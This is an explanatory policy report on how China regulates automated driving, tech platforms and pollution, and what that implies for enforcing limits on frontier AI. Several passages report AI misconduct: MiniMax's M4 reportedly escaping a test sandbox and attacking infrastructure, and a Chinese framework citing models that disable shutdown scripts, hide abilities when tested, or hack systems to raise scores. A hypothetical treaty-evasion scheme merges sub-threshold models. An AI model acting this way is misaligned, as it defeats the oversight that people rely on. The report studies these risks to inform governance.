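Chinese authorities have tightened some rules on automated driving and loosened others, depending on how much of the driving the car does. At level 2 on the usual scale, known in Chinese rules as combined driver assistance, the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions without constant supervision, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A level 4 car needs no human backup within its permitted conditions.

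China tightened its restrictions on level 2 driver-assistance systems after a fatal crash. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three students. The assistance system had been driving at 116 kilometres per hour until seconds before the crash. On 16 April the industry ministry summoned carmakers and told them not to advertise such systems as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving". It also told them to release fewer remote software updates, and not to use updates to test or improve driver assistance on customers' cars without approval.

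These measures restricted marketing and use. Carmakers could keep developing the software but could no longer test it on their customers. The systems remained popular. In the first half of 2026, 70% of new passenger cars in China had combined driver assistance, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). More than 30% had the advanced kind that follows a navigation route, like the system in the Xiaomi.

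The ministry is now turning the emergency instructions into permanent rules. The standard that Xinhua described takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets minimum requirements for how the system works, how it communicates with the driver, and what data it records. Investigators can then use those records to reconstruct a crash. Carmakers must also meet requirements on user instructions and training.

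By contrast, China has loosened restrictions on Level 3 and 4 automated driving through a series of permits. A company first tests its cars on closed tracks, then applies for permission to test them on public roads. In November 2023 the industry ministry and three other bodies added a stage in which a carmaker could seek approval for a model that ordinary drivers would eventually use. In June 2024 they chose nine groups of companies to take part.

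China approved the first two Level 3 (L3) models for open roads on 15 December 2025. Changan's Deepal SL03 may drive itself at up to 50 kilometres per hour in a single lane in traffic jams on certain expressways in Chongqing, China Daily reported. BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S may drive itself at up to 80 kilometres per hour on designated roads in Beijing. Both had passed product tests and safety evaluations, according to Yicai Global's *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*. The Beijing trial began with three licensed cars, and a driver must stay in the seat, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates*.

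In August 2026 the ministry announced a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard covers levels 3 and 4, and its final text was public by 1 September, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). With common requirements, regulators should be able to approve many more models without negotiating conditions for each.

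Staged permits slow use because each one limits the speed, the roads and the number of cars. A software failure would therefore affect only a few vehicles in slow traffic. Meanwhile, engineers can keep improving the software, and the results from one stage help the company apply for the next. A Changan official told Yicai Global that the company would widen the car's self-driving range through software updates as policy changed. This means a car can be on the road before regulators allow it to drive itself more widely.

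Regulators also benefit, because they can respond to an accident by narrowing a permit instead of banning the technology, and companies have a reason to cooperate because they want the next permit. The same approach could control the release of frontier AI models in stages, but not their training or internal use. That gap matters more for AI than for automated cars, which endanger the public only on the road.

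### Zhang's explanation for regulatory swings

The second games freeze was part of a much larger campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2022. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang uses that campaign to explain why Chinese regulation swings between laxity and crackdown.

For most of the 2010s, the government encouraged companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and rarely enforced competition or data law against them. Then in October 2020 Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma publicly accused financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ma also controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion, more than any before it. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

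Other agencies soon joined in. The competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in April 2021. In July the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after its shares began trading in New York, and the central government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. The games freeze and the new limit for minors followed in August. In April 2022, with the economy struggling under Covid lockdowns, the Party leadership promised to support the platform companies again. Regulators resumed game approvals that month.

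Zhang traces this pattern to the way authority works in China. The top leaders set the direction but cannot supervise every industry, so they leave the details to agencies. An agency takes a political risk if it acts against an industry the leaders favour. Companies also build relationships with officials and lobby for lenient treatment. Complaints from workers, users and smaller businesses build up, and the leaders may not learn how serious the problems are until a scandal or a public quarrel draws their attention.

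Once the leaders signal that they want action, the incentives reverse. Agencies compete to show loyalty and extend their powers. Each opens its own investigation, and nobody is responsible for the combined effect. Little slows the agencies down, because companies rarely challenge them in court. The result is often harsher than the leaders intended. Investors become alarmed and growth suffers, so the leaders call for restraint and the agencies become lenient again. Zhang describes the system as hierarchical, its enforcement as volatile and its results as fragile.

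The draft games rules of December 2023 fit the last part of her account well. An agency acted on what it thought the Party wanted, investors panicked, and within weeks the leadership put growth first. Chinese AI policy has also had looser and tighter phases.

### Objections to the account

Chen and Xu's account of limits on children's screen time, like Sheehan's account of the early AI rules, gives people outside the top leadership a larger role than Zhang's model does. Zhang includes companies and the public, but mainly as sources of pressure on the state. If they also help write the rules, policy may depend less on signals from the top than she suggests.

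The campaign may also have been less of a swing in policy than it looked. Chinese leaders said at the end of 2020 that they wanted to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". In 2021 the legislature passed major laws on data security and personal information. These laws outlasted the campaign, as did the restrictions on tutoring and children's gaming. On this view, the leaders changed the rules permanently and stopped punishing companies once they had complied. Enforcement became milder, but companies did not regain the freedom they had in 2019.

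The other cases in this section fit Zhang's model unevenly. GM crop approval took more than a decade and moved in one direction, without a crackdown. Permits for automated cars have widened gradually despite a fatal crash involving a related technology. The 2018 games freeze began during a reorganisation. Zhang developed her model from large consumer platforms, whose problems build up while officials overlook them. It may work less well for products that need government approval before sale, because an agency is involved from the start.

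Governments elsewhere also neglect young industries and then act after a scandal. To show that China's system causes unusually large swings, one would need to compare it with other countries facing the same companies and problems. The model is also hard to test because it does not predict how long each phase will last. An outsider in mid-2021 could have used it to predict that the campaign would ease, but not that it would ease in April 2022.

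### Who bears the cost

The contrast between two sets of gaming rules suggests why some restrictions last. The limit on minors affected a small part of Tencent's business and was popular with many parents. It outlasted both the licence freeze and the 2023 draft rules, which threatened spending by adults and were withdrawn after a month.

The same reasoning applies to crops. China gave up little by limiting planting while foreign grain seemed secure, and it ended the limit when leaders came to see imports as a danger. The tighter rules on driver assistance have lasted so far, and they appear to have done little harm to an industry that the government wants to promote.

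A limit on frontier AI would resemble the costly cases, because it would restrict companies that the government relies on for growth. GM crops are a particularly close parallel. Leaders lifted a long-standing restriction on a contested technology to depend less on other countries, and they would worry about relying on foreign AI at least as much as they do about relying on foreign soybeans.

None of these reversals required a vote by the legislature, and some were easy to miss. The ministry loosened its control over the area planted with GM corn by omitting one sentence from a list of seed varieties. American officials noticed because the list was public and they were following a market that mattered to their farmers. If China loosened unpublished guidance to AI companies, outsiders would have no such list to check.

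## How local officials and companies carry out or evade national restrictions

National leaders chose to loosen the limits on GM crops and game approvals. But a restriction can also fail while they still want it, because they depend on local officials to enforce it and on companies to obey it. Xiao Yi, the city Party chief who helped a cryptocurrency mine pose as a cloud-computing business, is an extreme example. Air pollution gives better evidence of how common evasion is, because researchers can measure the air before, during and after inspections.

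### From Beijing to the factory gate

A campaign usually starts with a signal from top leaders. After weeks of hazardous smog in Beijing in 2013, Xi declared "war" on air pollution, signalling to officials that clean air now mattered more to their careers. Superiors gave local leaders pollution targets and considered the results when deciding promotions. Many local leaders evaded the targets. In July 2015 a Party reform commission proposed central inspection teams, modelled on those that had recently investigated corruption.

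*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) describes the first round of central environmental inspections, which reached every mainland province by the end of 2017. Most inspectors came from the environment ministry and the Party's central offices. Provincial governments learned the details at most six weeks in advance. Each team spent about a month in a province, visited factories without warning and opened telephone hotlines for residents. It passed complaints to city environmental bureaus, which had to check them under the team's supervision. After leaving, the team sent its findings to the provincial government, and each city had 30 days to send the State Council a plan for fixing the problems.

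The inspection teams received about 135,000 complaints. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023) reports that the authorities punished some 29,000 companies, detained 1,527 people and held 18,199 officials accountable. Fines totaled 1.43 billion yuan, or about 49,000 yuan (under $8,000) per punished company, which a large factory could easily afford. Fewer than 5% of the officials ranked as high as a county leader. After the inspectors left, the local bureaus that had overlooked the violations took charge again.

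### Why the central government uses campaigns

China's leaders pursue many goals, including growth, clean air and social stability, and they lack the staff to enforce every rule. A campaign lets them concentrate people on one problem for a short time. Agencies that normally work separately share information and form joint task forces, then go back to working separately when the leaders turn to other problems. In an interview with Current Digest of the Chinese Press (2026), the political scientist Vivian Zhan described the resulting state capacity as "impressive but episodic".

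Zhan argues that uneven enforcement is often deliberate, because by punishing some polluters a government can put pressure on the rest without closing the employers a city relies on. Another political scientist, Denise van der Kamp, sees more weakness than strategy in how pollution rules are enforced. She told Goron (2023), in *Clean Air at What Cost?*, about what she calls blunt force regulation, such as orders to close factories across an area regardless of how much each one pollutes. These orders eliminate jobs, reduce revenue, and hurt companies that have already paid for cleaner equipment. She thinks leaders accept these losses because local officials have failed to enforce ordinary standards, and a blanket closure leaves those officials nothing to decide. One official told her that such closures also suit local bureaucrats, because nobody then asks which of them had protected a polluter.

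If uneven enforcement is mostly the leadership's choice, the leadership could enforce a limit on frontier AI by making it a priority. If uneven enforcement mostly reflects weak control, the leadership might have to shut whole data centres to be sure of stopping forbidden training.

### Why local officials protect companies

The central government relies on local officials to enforce its restrictions, but those officials know more about the work and want something different. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. Superiors have long rewarded local officials for growth and investment, and a successful company also brings their city prestige. An official has a reason to shield the company when these benefits outweigh the likely punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

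City environmental bureaus were badly placed to resist local leaders. From 2014 to 2018, the years Shen and colleagues studied, a city's bureau answered to both the provincial bureau and the city government. The city government managed the bureau and controlled its finances, so city leaders could order it to go easy on a favoured company. Some bureaus also received part of the pollution fees and fines, so they earned more if the pollution continued. Reforms have since made city bureaus answer mainly to the province, but provincial governments have their own interests. In March 2015, the central government began letting them approve environmental assessments for new coal projects, and they approved so many that it had to halt new projects.

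Laoganma, which makes a popular sauce, was a major taxpayer in the city of Guiyang. To attract one of its plants, the city agreed to pay for the company's pollution control and signed a contract restricting environmental enforcement at the plant. Residents complained repeatedly about greasy fumes, and the local environmental bureau knew about them for years, but little was done. When central inspectors reached the province in April 2017, they received 19 complaints about Laoganma in three days. The inspectors, the city and the province then all put pressure on the company, which eventually moved its factory and changed its technology.

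### Falsified readings

Local officials can also alter the figures that their superiors use to judge them. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) measured this with 654 comparisons of reported PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after a city's air monitoring became automatic. The air would hardly have changed overnight, so a sudden jump in the readings points to earlier under-reporting. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If manipulation explains the whole jump, the old figures had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

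Automated monitoring made it harder to invent air-quality figures, so some officials interfered with the instruments. In the city of Linfen, people tampered with six automatic stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018, according to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data*. The head of the city's environmental bureau had asked an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. The tamperers were promised 3,000 yuan a month and received masks and helmets to hide their faces. A court sentenced the bureau chief and four others to between six months and two years in prison. InforMEA, an environmental law portal, summarises a similar case in Xi'an that became a national guiding case. Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) reports the environment ministry's complaint that mist cannons, which spray water to clear dust,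 had interfered with monitors elsewhere.

Companies' own pollution readings may also be unreliable. Coal power plants use monitors in their chimneys to measure sulphur dioxide (SO₂), a gas released by burning coal. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) found that the concentrations plants reported fell by 13.9% after stricter standards took effect in July 2014, but satellite measurements fell by only about half as much on average. Satellites also pick up SO₂ from other sources, so the gap does not prove that the plants cheated.

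To guard against tampering, the ministry had outside contractors install the chimney monitors, required companies to put cameras beside them, and used algorithms to find suspicious readings. Shen and colleagues cite a comparison of the monitors' readings with on-site tests that found no significant manipulation, though companies may have switched monitors off when emissions rose. In September 2026 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, announced another campaign against monitoring fraud and said that cheating by monitoring agencies remained a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026).

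### Pollution before, during and after a visit

Karplus and Wu tested whether inspections made the air cleaner, and for how long. They studied 973 coal power plants in 89 cities across six provinces, using SO₂ readings from the public air monitor nearest to each plant. The inspection schedule made a fair comparison possible, because every province received a visit and the order did not depend on how polluted it was. Karplus and Wu used difference-in-differences, as George and colleagues did for the mining ban, to compare plants in inspected cities with similar plants elsewhere. In simplified form, their equation was:

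logarithm of SO₂ = δ × (visit announced) + λ × (inspectors present) + ξ × (inspectors gone) + the plant's usual level + changes common to all plants that week

While inspectors were present, SO₂ pollution was an estimated 22% to 24% lower than it had been 7 to 12 weeks before they arrived.

The improvement faded after the inspectors left. In the raw city averages, the gap between inspected and other cities closed after about eight weeks. In the regression, SO₂ near the plants returned to its starting level between 24 and 36 weeks after the visit. A later version of the analysis compared inspected cities with those still awaiting a visit. It estimated the fall at 25% to 52% and the reversal at 54% to 62% on average, so part of the gain may have lasted.

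Plants could clean up this quickly because about 80% of them already had scrubbers, devices that remove SO₂ from chimney gas. By one estimate, running a scrubber costs a quarter of a generator's profit margin. To see whether plants had burned less coal, Karplus and Wu looked at nitrogen oxides, which rise and fall with a plant's output. These fell by only 3% to 7% during inspections, so most of the improvement must have come from turning the scrubbers on. After the inspections, output stayed above its earlier level for nearly six months, probably to make up for lost production.

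State-owned plants that answered to provincial or national authorities cut pollution as much as other plants during a visit but went back to polluting sooner. City officials found it hard to discipline companies that outranked them. Plants without scrubbers stayed cleaner than those with them, perhaps because regulators treated owning a scrubber as proof of using it. The environment ministry could see air readings from across the country throughout, but this information alone did not stop pollution from returning.

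Other studies disagree about how long the effect lasted. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that the first round had lasting effects, mainly on PM10 and SO₂. But *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found no significant effect on SO₂, though particles and carbon monoxide fell. *Centralizing Trends and Pollution Law Enforcement in China* (van Rooij, Zhu and colleagues), which looked at pollution enforcement more broadly, found that greater central control had made enforcement stricter and more frequent but had reduced pollution only slightly.

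The best evidence that inspections changed behaviour for longer comes from Shen and colleagues, who combined confidential government records on emissions and company output. They compared companies of similar size in the same province, which can differ in importance to their cities because some cities are much smaller than others. Before the inspections, companies that mattered more to their city broke emission standards more often. The published version, by Shen, Wang and Zhang (2025), also found that these companies had faced fewer penalties. These gaps narrowed considerably, even between visits, once the government began repeating the inspections.

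This is compatible with Karplus and Wu's findings. If every plant returned to its old habits, average pollution would rise again, but the most influential companies might still have lost their special treatment. The first round was also unusual because nobody knew whether the inspectors would come back. Once the government announced further rounds, protecting a polluter became riskier even when no inspectors were present.

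The government has since made inspections a regular part of the system. Rules issued in May 2025 count inspection results in officials' performance evaluations (Hou, *New guideline bolsters green inspections*, 2025). That month, central teams set out to inspect three centrally owned companies directly, along with five provinces (Xinhua, *China launches first environmental inspections under new regulations*, 2025). In October 2026, they turned to the national ministries for housing and agriculture. An environmental code that took effect that August now gives the inspections a basis in law (Xinhua, *China deploys five teams for latest batch of environmental inspections*, 2026).

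### How an AI treaty might fail below the top

The same problems could undermine an international agreement on AI. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would start with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI models. Each country would have a regulator, independent of its politicians, that could license developers, stop training runs and dissolve companies. Besides the risk that China's national leaders might abandon the treaty, a critique written for a 2025 policy research sprint identified three weak points below the national leadership.

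Chinese regulators lack the independence the plan requires, and they also face pressure from companies and local governments. In the critique's hypothetical example, a regulator first overlooks one under-reported training run, then accepts a test in which a model has hidden its abilities. Each concession seems small, but together they let a laboratory exceed the limit.

Local governments might also protect a laboratory that brings them investment and prestige. The critique cites "regional champions" such as iFlytek, a speech-recognition company in Anhui. Officials might soften the company's safety assessments or delay inspections, much as officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect local factories.

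The third weakness is that the treaty plan relies partly on companies to supervise themselves, and Chinese companies' oversight committees often lack the independence or technical skill to challenge managers. The critique cites the shopping company Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in the Android operating system to collect users' data. It also describes a hypothetical laboratory that trains several models, each just below the permitted amount of compute, and then merges them into a far more capable system. Merging might not produce such a jump, but a committee that checked only the paperwork for each run would miss the attempt.

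The critique accepts that a treaty with China could still be useful, and proposes relying on technical competence, transparency and outside oversight instead of the regulator's independence. Its model is China's civil nuclear industry, because regulators there work under Party-led ministries and international inspectors also visit. Central inspection teams could bypass local officials, as they did over pollution. An international body could also give local authorities training and equipment, which would help the body see what they were doing without openly accusing them of cheating.

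A more controversial proposal would use the existing Party committees inside technology companies, whose members could report violations upward without going through the city government. The critique cites research that associates greater Party involvement with more transparent food-safety regulation. But the committees would promote whatever the leadership wanted at the time, so if it wanted faster AI development, they would have little reason to report a company that broke the limit.

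Technical competence seems the most useful of these remedies, and the CAC has had to learn much of what it knows from the companies it regulates. Central control is less reliable than the critique suggests. The power plants that reported to higher levels of government resumed polluting soonest, so moving a laboratory out of a city's control could make it harder to discipline unless central inspectors stayed.

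### A few laboratories instead of thousands of factories

Pollution inspectors had tens of thousands of sites to watch (the ministry's automatic chimney monitors alone covered nearly 30,000 plants), and power plants switched off their scrubbers between visits. But frontier AI development in China depends on a handful of companies and on very large data centres, so the central government could keep its own staff at each company all year instead of sending a team for a month. This would leave no gap between visits and make the central government much less dependent on local officials.

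Local governments have resisted central control over data centres. By April 2025 they had backed the construction of more than 200 AI data centres, most of them small, according to Trivium China's *NDRC probes AI data center boom amid inefficiency concerns* (2025). Competition between governments has left many centres idle, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI and computing power, which Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) called a rare rebuke. The NDRC had already barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects and begun to require minimum rates of use, Malay Mail (2025) reported.

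Some localities apparently responded by building computing centres under other names, according to *Competition in the computing power investment sector intensifies* (2026), an article on an investment-promotion site. In July 2026, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) reported rumours of new guidance on what local governments could build. The NDRC wanted to prevent waste, not to slow AI, but local officials' fear of falling behind their neighbours gave them a motive for evasion that they would also have under a limit on frontier models.

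Most of these centres would be too small to train frontier models, so a county's disguising one is weak evidence that a city could hide a frontier training run from the central government.

Having so few companies to supervise also has a drawback, because each one matters more. Before the inspections, the companies most important to their cities' economies broke the most rules. A leading AI laboratory would be valuable to both its city and national leaders, so inspectors might find a violation easily but still hesitate to stop the company's work.

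Officials enforcing limits on frontier AI would also lose the public's help. Neighbours of the chilli sauce maker Laoganma could smell its fumes and call a hotline, but people living beside a data centre cannot tell what its chips are training. Reports would have to come from employees, who would risk their jobs.

A temporary lapse in compliance would also do more lasting damage with AI limits than with pollution rules. A power plant that runs its scrubber for only two months a year still makes the air cleaner during that time, but a laboratory that broke a limit for two months could keep the model it had trained, and inspectors who returned later might be unable to find every copy.

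## What Chinese authorities can already control in frontier AI development

A forbidden model is hard to recover once it exists, so a limit on frontier AI would have to work before training is finished. China's binding AI rules mostly apply later, when a company offers a model to the public. Officials have strong powers over the chips, buildings and electricity that training requires, but they have used these powers mainly for industrial and energy policy.

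| Step | What applies in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Instructions against certain Nvidia chips | Unpublished, but hard for a company to ignore |
| Building and powering a data centre | Project approval, energy review, grid connection | Binding |
| Research and training | Ethics review | Binding |
| Research and training | AI Safety Governance Framework, company commitments | Voluntary |
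| Internal use | General laws on data, cybersecurity and crime | Binding, but not written for frontier AI |
| Release to the public in China | Registration, security assessment, labels | Binding |
| Publishing a model for download | Companies' own risk policies | Voluntary |
| Transfer abroad | Export controls on leading models | Proposed |

### Chips, buildings and electricity

A large data centre in China must pass an energy review before construction, and it needs a connection to a grid run by state companies. Officials can block a site before it opens or disconnect it later, as they did with cryptocurrency mines. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) can also restrict data centres through its authority over investment, which it has used to curb small local computing projects.

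Officials can also choose the equipment for computing centres built with public money. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the authorities had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

All these powers affect how much compute exists and who owns it, but officials can't use them to find out what a company is doing with it. To enforce a limit on training, the authorities would need data-centre operators to report what their largest customers run. Shanghai's 2022 pledge against cryptocurrency mining, which made operators check their own premises, is a small precedent.

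### What the chip instructions show

The unpublished instructions of 2025 and 2026 against buying three Nvidia chips are good evidence that Chinese authorities can restrain the country's AI companies. The companies wanted the chips for their AI work, but a regulator could tell them to give up the purchase without publishing a rule or going to court. Few governments could do this to their largest technology companies so quickly. The same officials could presumably tell these companies not to begin a training run above a certain size.

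The episode is much weaker evidence that Chinese leaders would want to give such an order, because its aim was self-reliance in chips. Companies might lose performance or time but remained free to train the strongest models they could. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Given that concern, the government is unlikely to create a chip shortage deliberately.

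Self-reliance could still make a later limit easier to enforce. As long as Chinese laboratories depend on foreign chips, the US government controls part of their supply. If they depended on Chinese chips instead, officials in Beijing could count and allocate the chips at a small number of factories. But foreign governments would lose some of the information they now get from export sales.

### The research exemption

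China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The exemption covers internal use as well as research, so a company can train a model more capable than any on the market and give it to thousands of its own engineers without registering it.

This made sense for rules about what the public sees, since a model that nobody outside the company can use cannot spread false news. It makes much less sense if the danger comes from the model itself. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax described what its new model, M4, had done during testing and training. M4 could combine software flaws to escape from an isolated test environment, gain control of outside machines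 and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its defences, restricted some capabilities in the public version and said it would provide them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. These were MiniMax's own decisions, and a less careful company could have kept using the model internally without changing anything.

Registration affects training indirectly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the national standard of April 2025 on how companies should prepare a model for release. A company must have documents showing that its training data and labelling followed the rules, and a plan for monitoring the service. It must then test the model for 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination and unreliable answers. So a developer that hopes to release a model has to follow the data rules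 from the start. But the standard does not limit a model's compute or capability, and a developer that never releases the model can ignore it.

The authorities have restricted internal use of AI by people who work for the state. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate a computer by itself, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. According to Zhang and colleagues, central regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The state could impose these restrictions as an owner and employer, but most of the leading AI laboratories are private, so a similar order to them would need a different legal basis or would have to be informal, like the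 chip instructions.

### Release and transfer abroad

Chinese authorities have the most control when a company releases a model, because the company must then register the model and label its output. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), enforcement increased during 2026, mainly because of the labelling rules and new industry-specific rules.

Courts can also act after someone is harmed. The Supreme People's Court has told judges to hold providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault, as Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. The risk of liability gives companies a reason to be careful about products, but lawsuits would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

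China may next restrict AI exports. Proposed rules would cover top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models on which developers build other products), advanced agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). Export controls keep a technology in the country but do not stop anyone from developing it. The proposed rules would still require officials to decide which models count as the most advanced, and a limit on frontier AI would need a similar definition.

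### Ethics review before training

The 2023 measures on ethics review, which also govern embryo research, are the main binding rules that can apply to an AI model before anyone trains it. A company's own committee does the first review, and outside experts must also review some AI projects. These include systems that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk.

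A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly fit the first description. A model that a laboratory trains only to speed up its own AI research might fit neither, even though it could be more dangerous. Without a new law, the authorities could make the measures a real control over training by adding frontier models to the list for outside review. The outside experts would then need some way to judge a model's likely capabilities before it was trained.

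### Cybersecurity law and emergency plans

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. The law now refers to monitoring and assessing the risks of AI and overseeing its security. It is binding, but the new text mostly sets goals for the state and does not require developers to pass a test before they train a model. The amendment may matter more as a legal basis for later ministry rules.

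China also treats AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The plan directs government bodies, and the Emergency Response Law behind it is binding. TC260 issued detailed guidelines for AI companies in September 2025, but these are voluntary. They sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time.

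Under the Emergency Response Law, officials divide an emergency into four phases. Zhang and colleagues suggest what each would require for frontier AI.

| Phase | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Define dangerous capabilities and plan safeguards for each; set up direct contact between developers and the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch computing clusters for signs that an AI system is copying itself |
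| Response and rescue | Suspend access to a dangerous model, including inside the company; report the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate what failed without assigning blame; rehearse with simulated incidents |

They find a gap in the first two phases. Existing Chinese rules require companies to assess models before release and report incidents, but the rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security failures. Little in them would lead a company to notice during development that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or might escape human control.

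### A proposal to extend registration

Zhang and colleagues propose to fill this gap with frontier safety policies, which several Western laboratories already have. In these policies, a developer states in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what result would cross a threshold, and what it will then do. For example, a company might decide to restrict access to a model and protect it more heavily against theft if it could give a beginner serious help in making a pathogen.

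The proposal would use the CAC's existing registration system. A company would have to submit a safety policy with its other documents, and its model would have to pass tests for catastrophic risks in addition to the 31 risks already covered. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit institute, has published tests that could be used. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or require particular safeguards at fixed thresholds.

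A February 2024 draft of the registration standard told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI systems that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues argue that TC260 could develop this instruction into a full standard.

They want the policies to be compulsory because companies can change voluntary ones. In February 2026 the US company Anthropic, which had published the first such policy, dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It said a single company could not solve a collective problem.

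The proposal is realistic because it needs few new rules or institutions, but like registration, it would not cover a company that kept its model internal. It would affect training only indirectly. Each policy would have to include thresholds beyond the current model's abilities, so a company that released one model would already have a plan for the next. Whether it followed that plan during training would depend on whether regulators checked. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may under-report their results and that tests can miss unanticipated risks.

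### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It drafted the text with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The first version, in 2024, already included the possibility of a future AI system acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing so.

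The 2026 version treats some of these dangers as current. TC260 writes in the preface that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether it develops beyond their ability to predict or control it. The text describes reported cases of models disabling their shutdown scripts or hiding their abilities after recognising a test. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and hacked real systems to improve their test scores. US laboratories have raised much the same concerns.

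The framework includes guidelines for research and development, a stage that the generative AI measures leave out. It is not mandatory, but regulators might use it as a benchmark, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly thought that the second version, whose contributors included Alibaba and Huawei, might become a foundation for later policy.

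TC260 also calls AI innovation the first priority. It asks regulators to act promptly against threats to human survival, but otherwise to tolerate new technology and give developers room to make and correct mistakes. A regulator following this advice would try to make a powerful model safer before considering whether to stop its training.

In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies took the same approach in more specific guidance on AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has advocated. Chinese standards do allow developers to commission outside safety assessments.

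### What companies have promised

The strongest promise any Chinese company has made about development dates from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below them. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, eventually signed. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, but none of the three had done so by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some foreign signatories had not either.

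In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments that included testing models before release and throughout their use. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found much of the wording close to the Seoul text, but the Chinese version did not commit companies to thresholds they would refuse to cross. Singer suggested that the government wanted to avoid seeming to overregulate after its crackdown on technology companies.

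Both sets of promises are voluntary. The Chinese promises may matter more than their voluntary status suggests, because an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology organised them. Singer points out that earlier recommendations and a pledge from the same alliance helped shape the binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Developers' performance so far is mixed. A survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a detailed framework for other developers to adopt. Its "yellow lines" call for more safeguards, and its "red lines" can lead a developer to stop further development or release.

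DeepSeek published its own risk policy on 3 December 2026. As Liu (2026) describes it in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with those that already exist:

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the model |
|---|---|---|
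| L1 | Below the strongest model anyone can download | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that level, but below the strongest models available only as online services | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the strongest models of all | Committee approval and proof of a sufficient safety margin |

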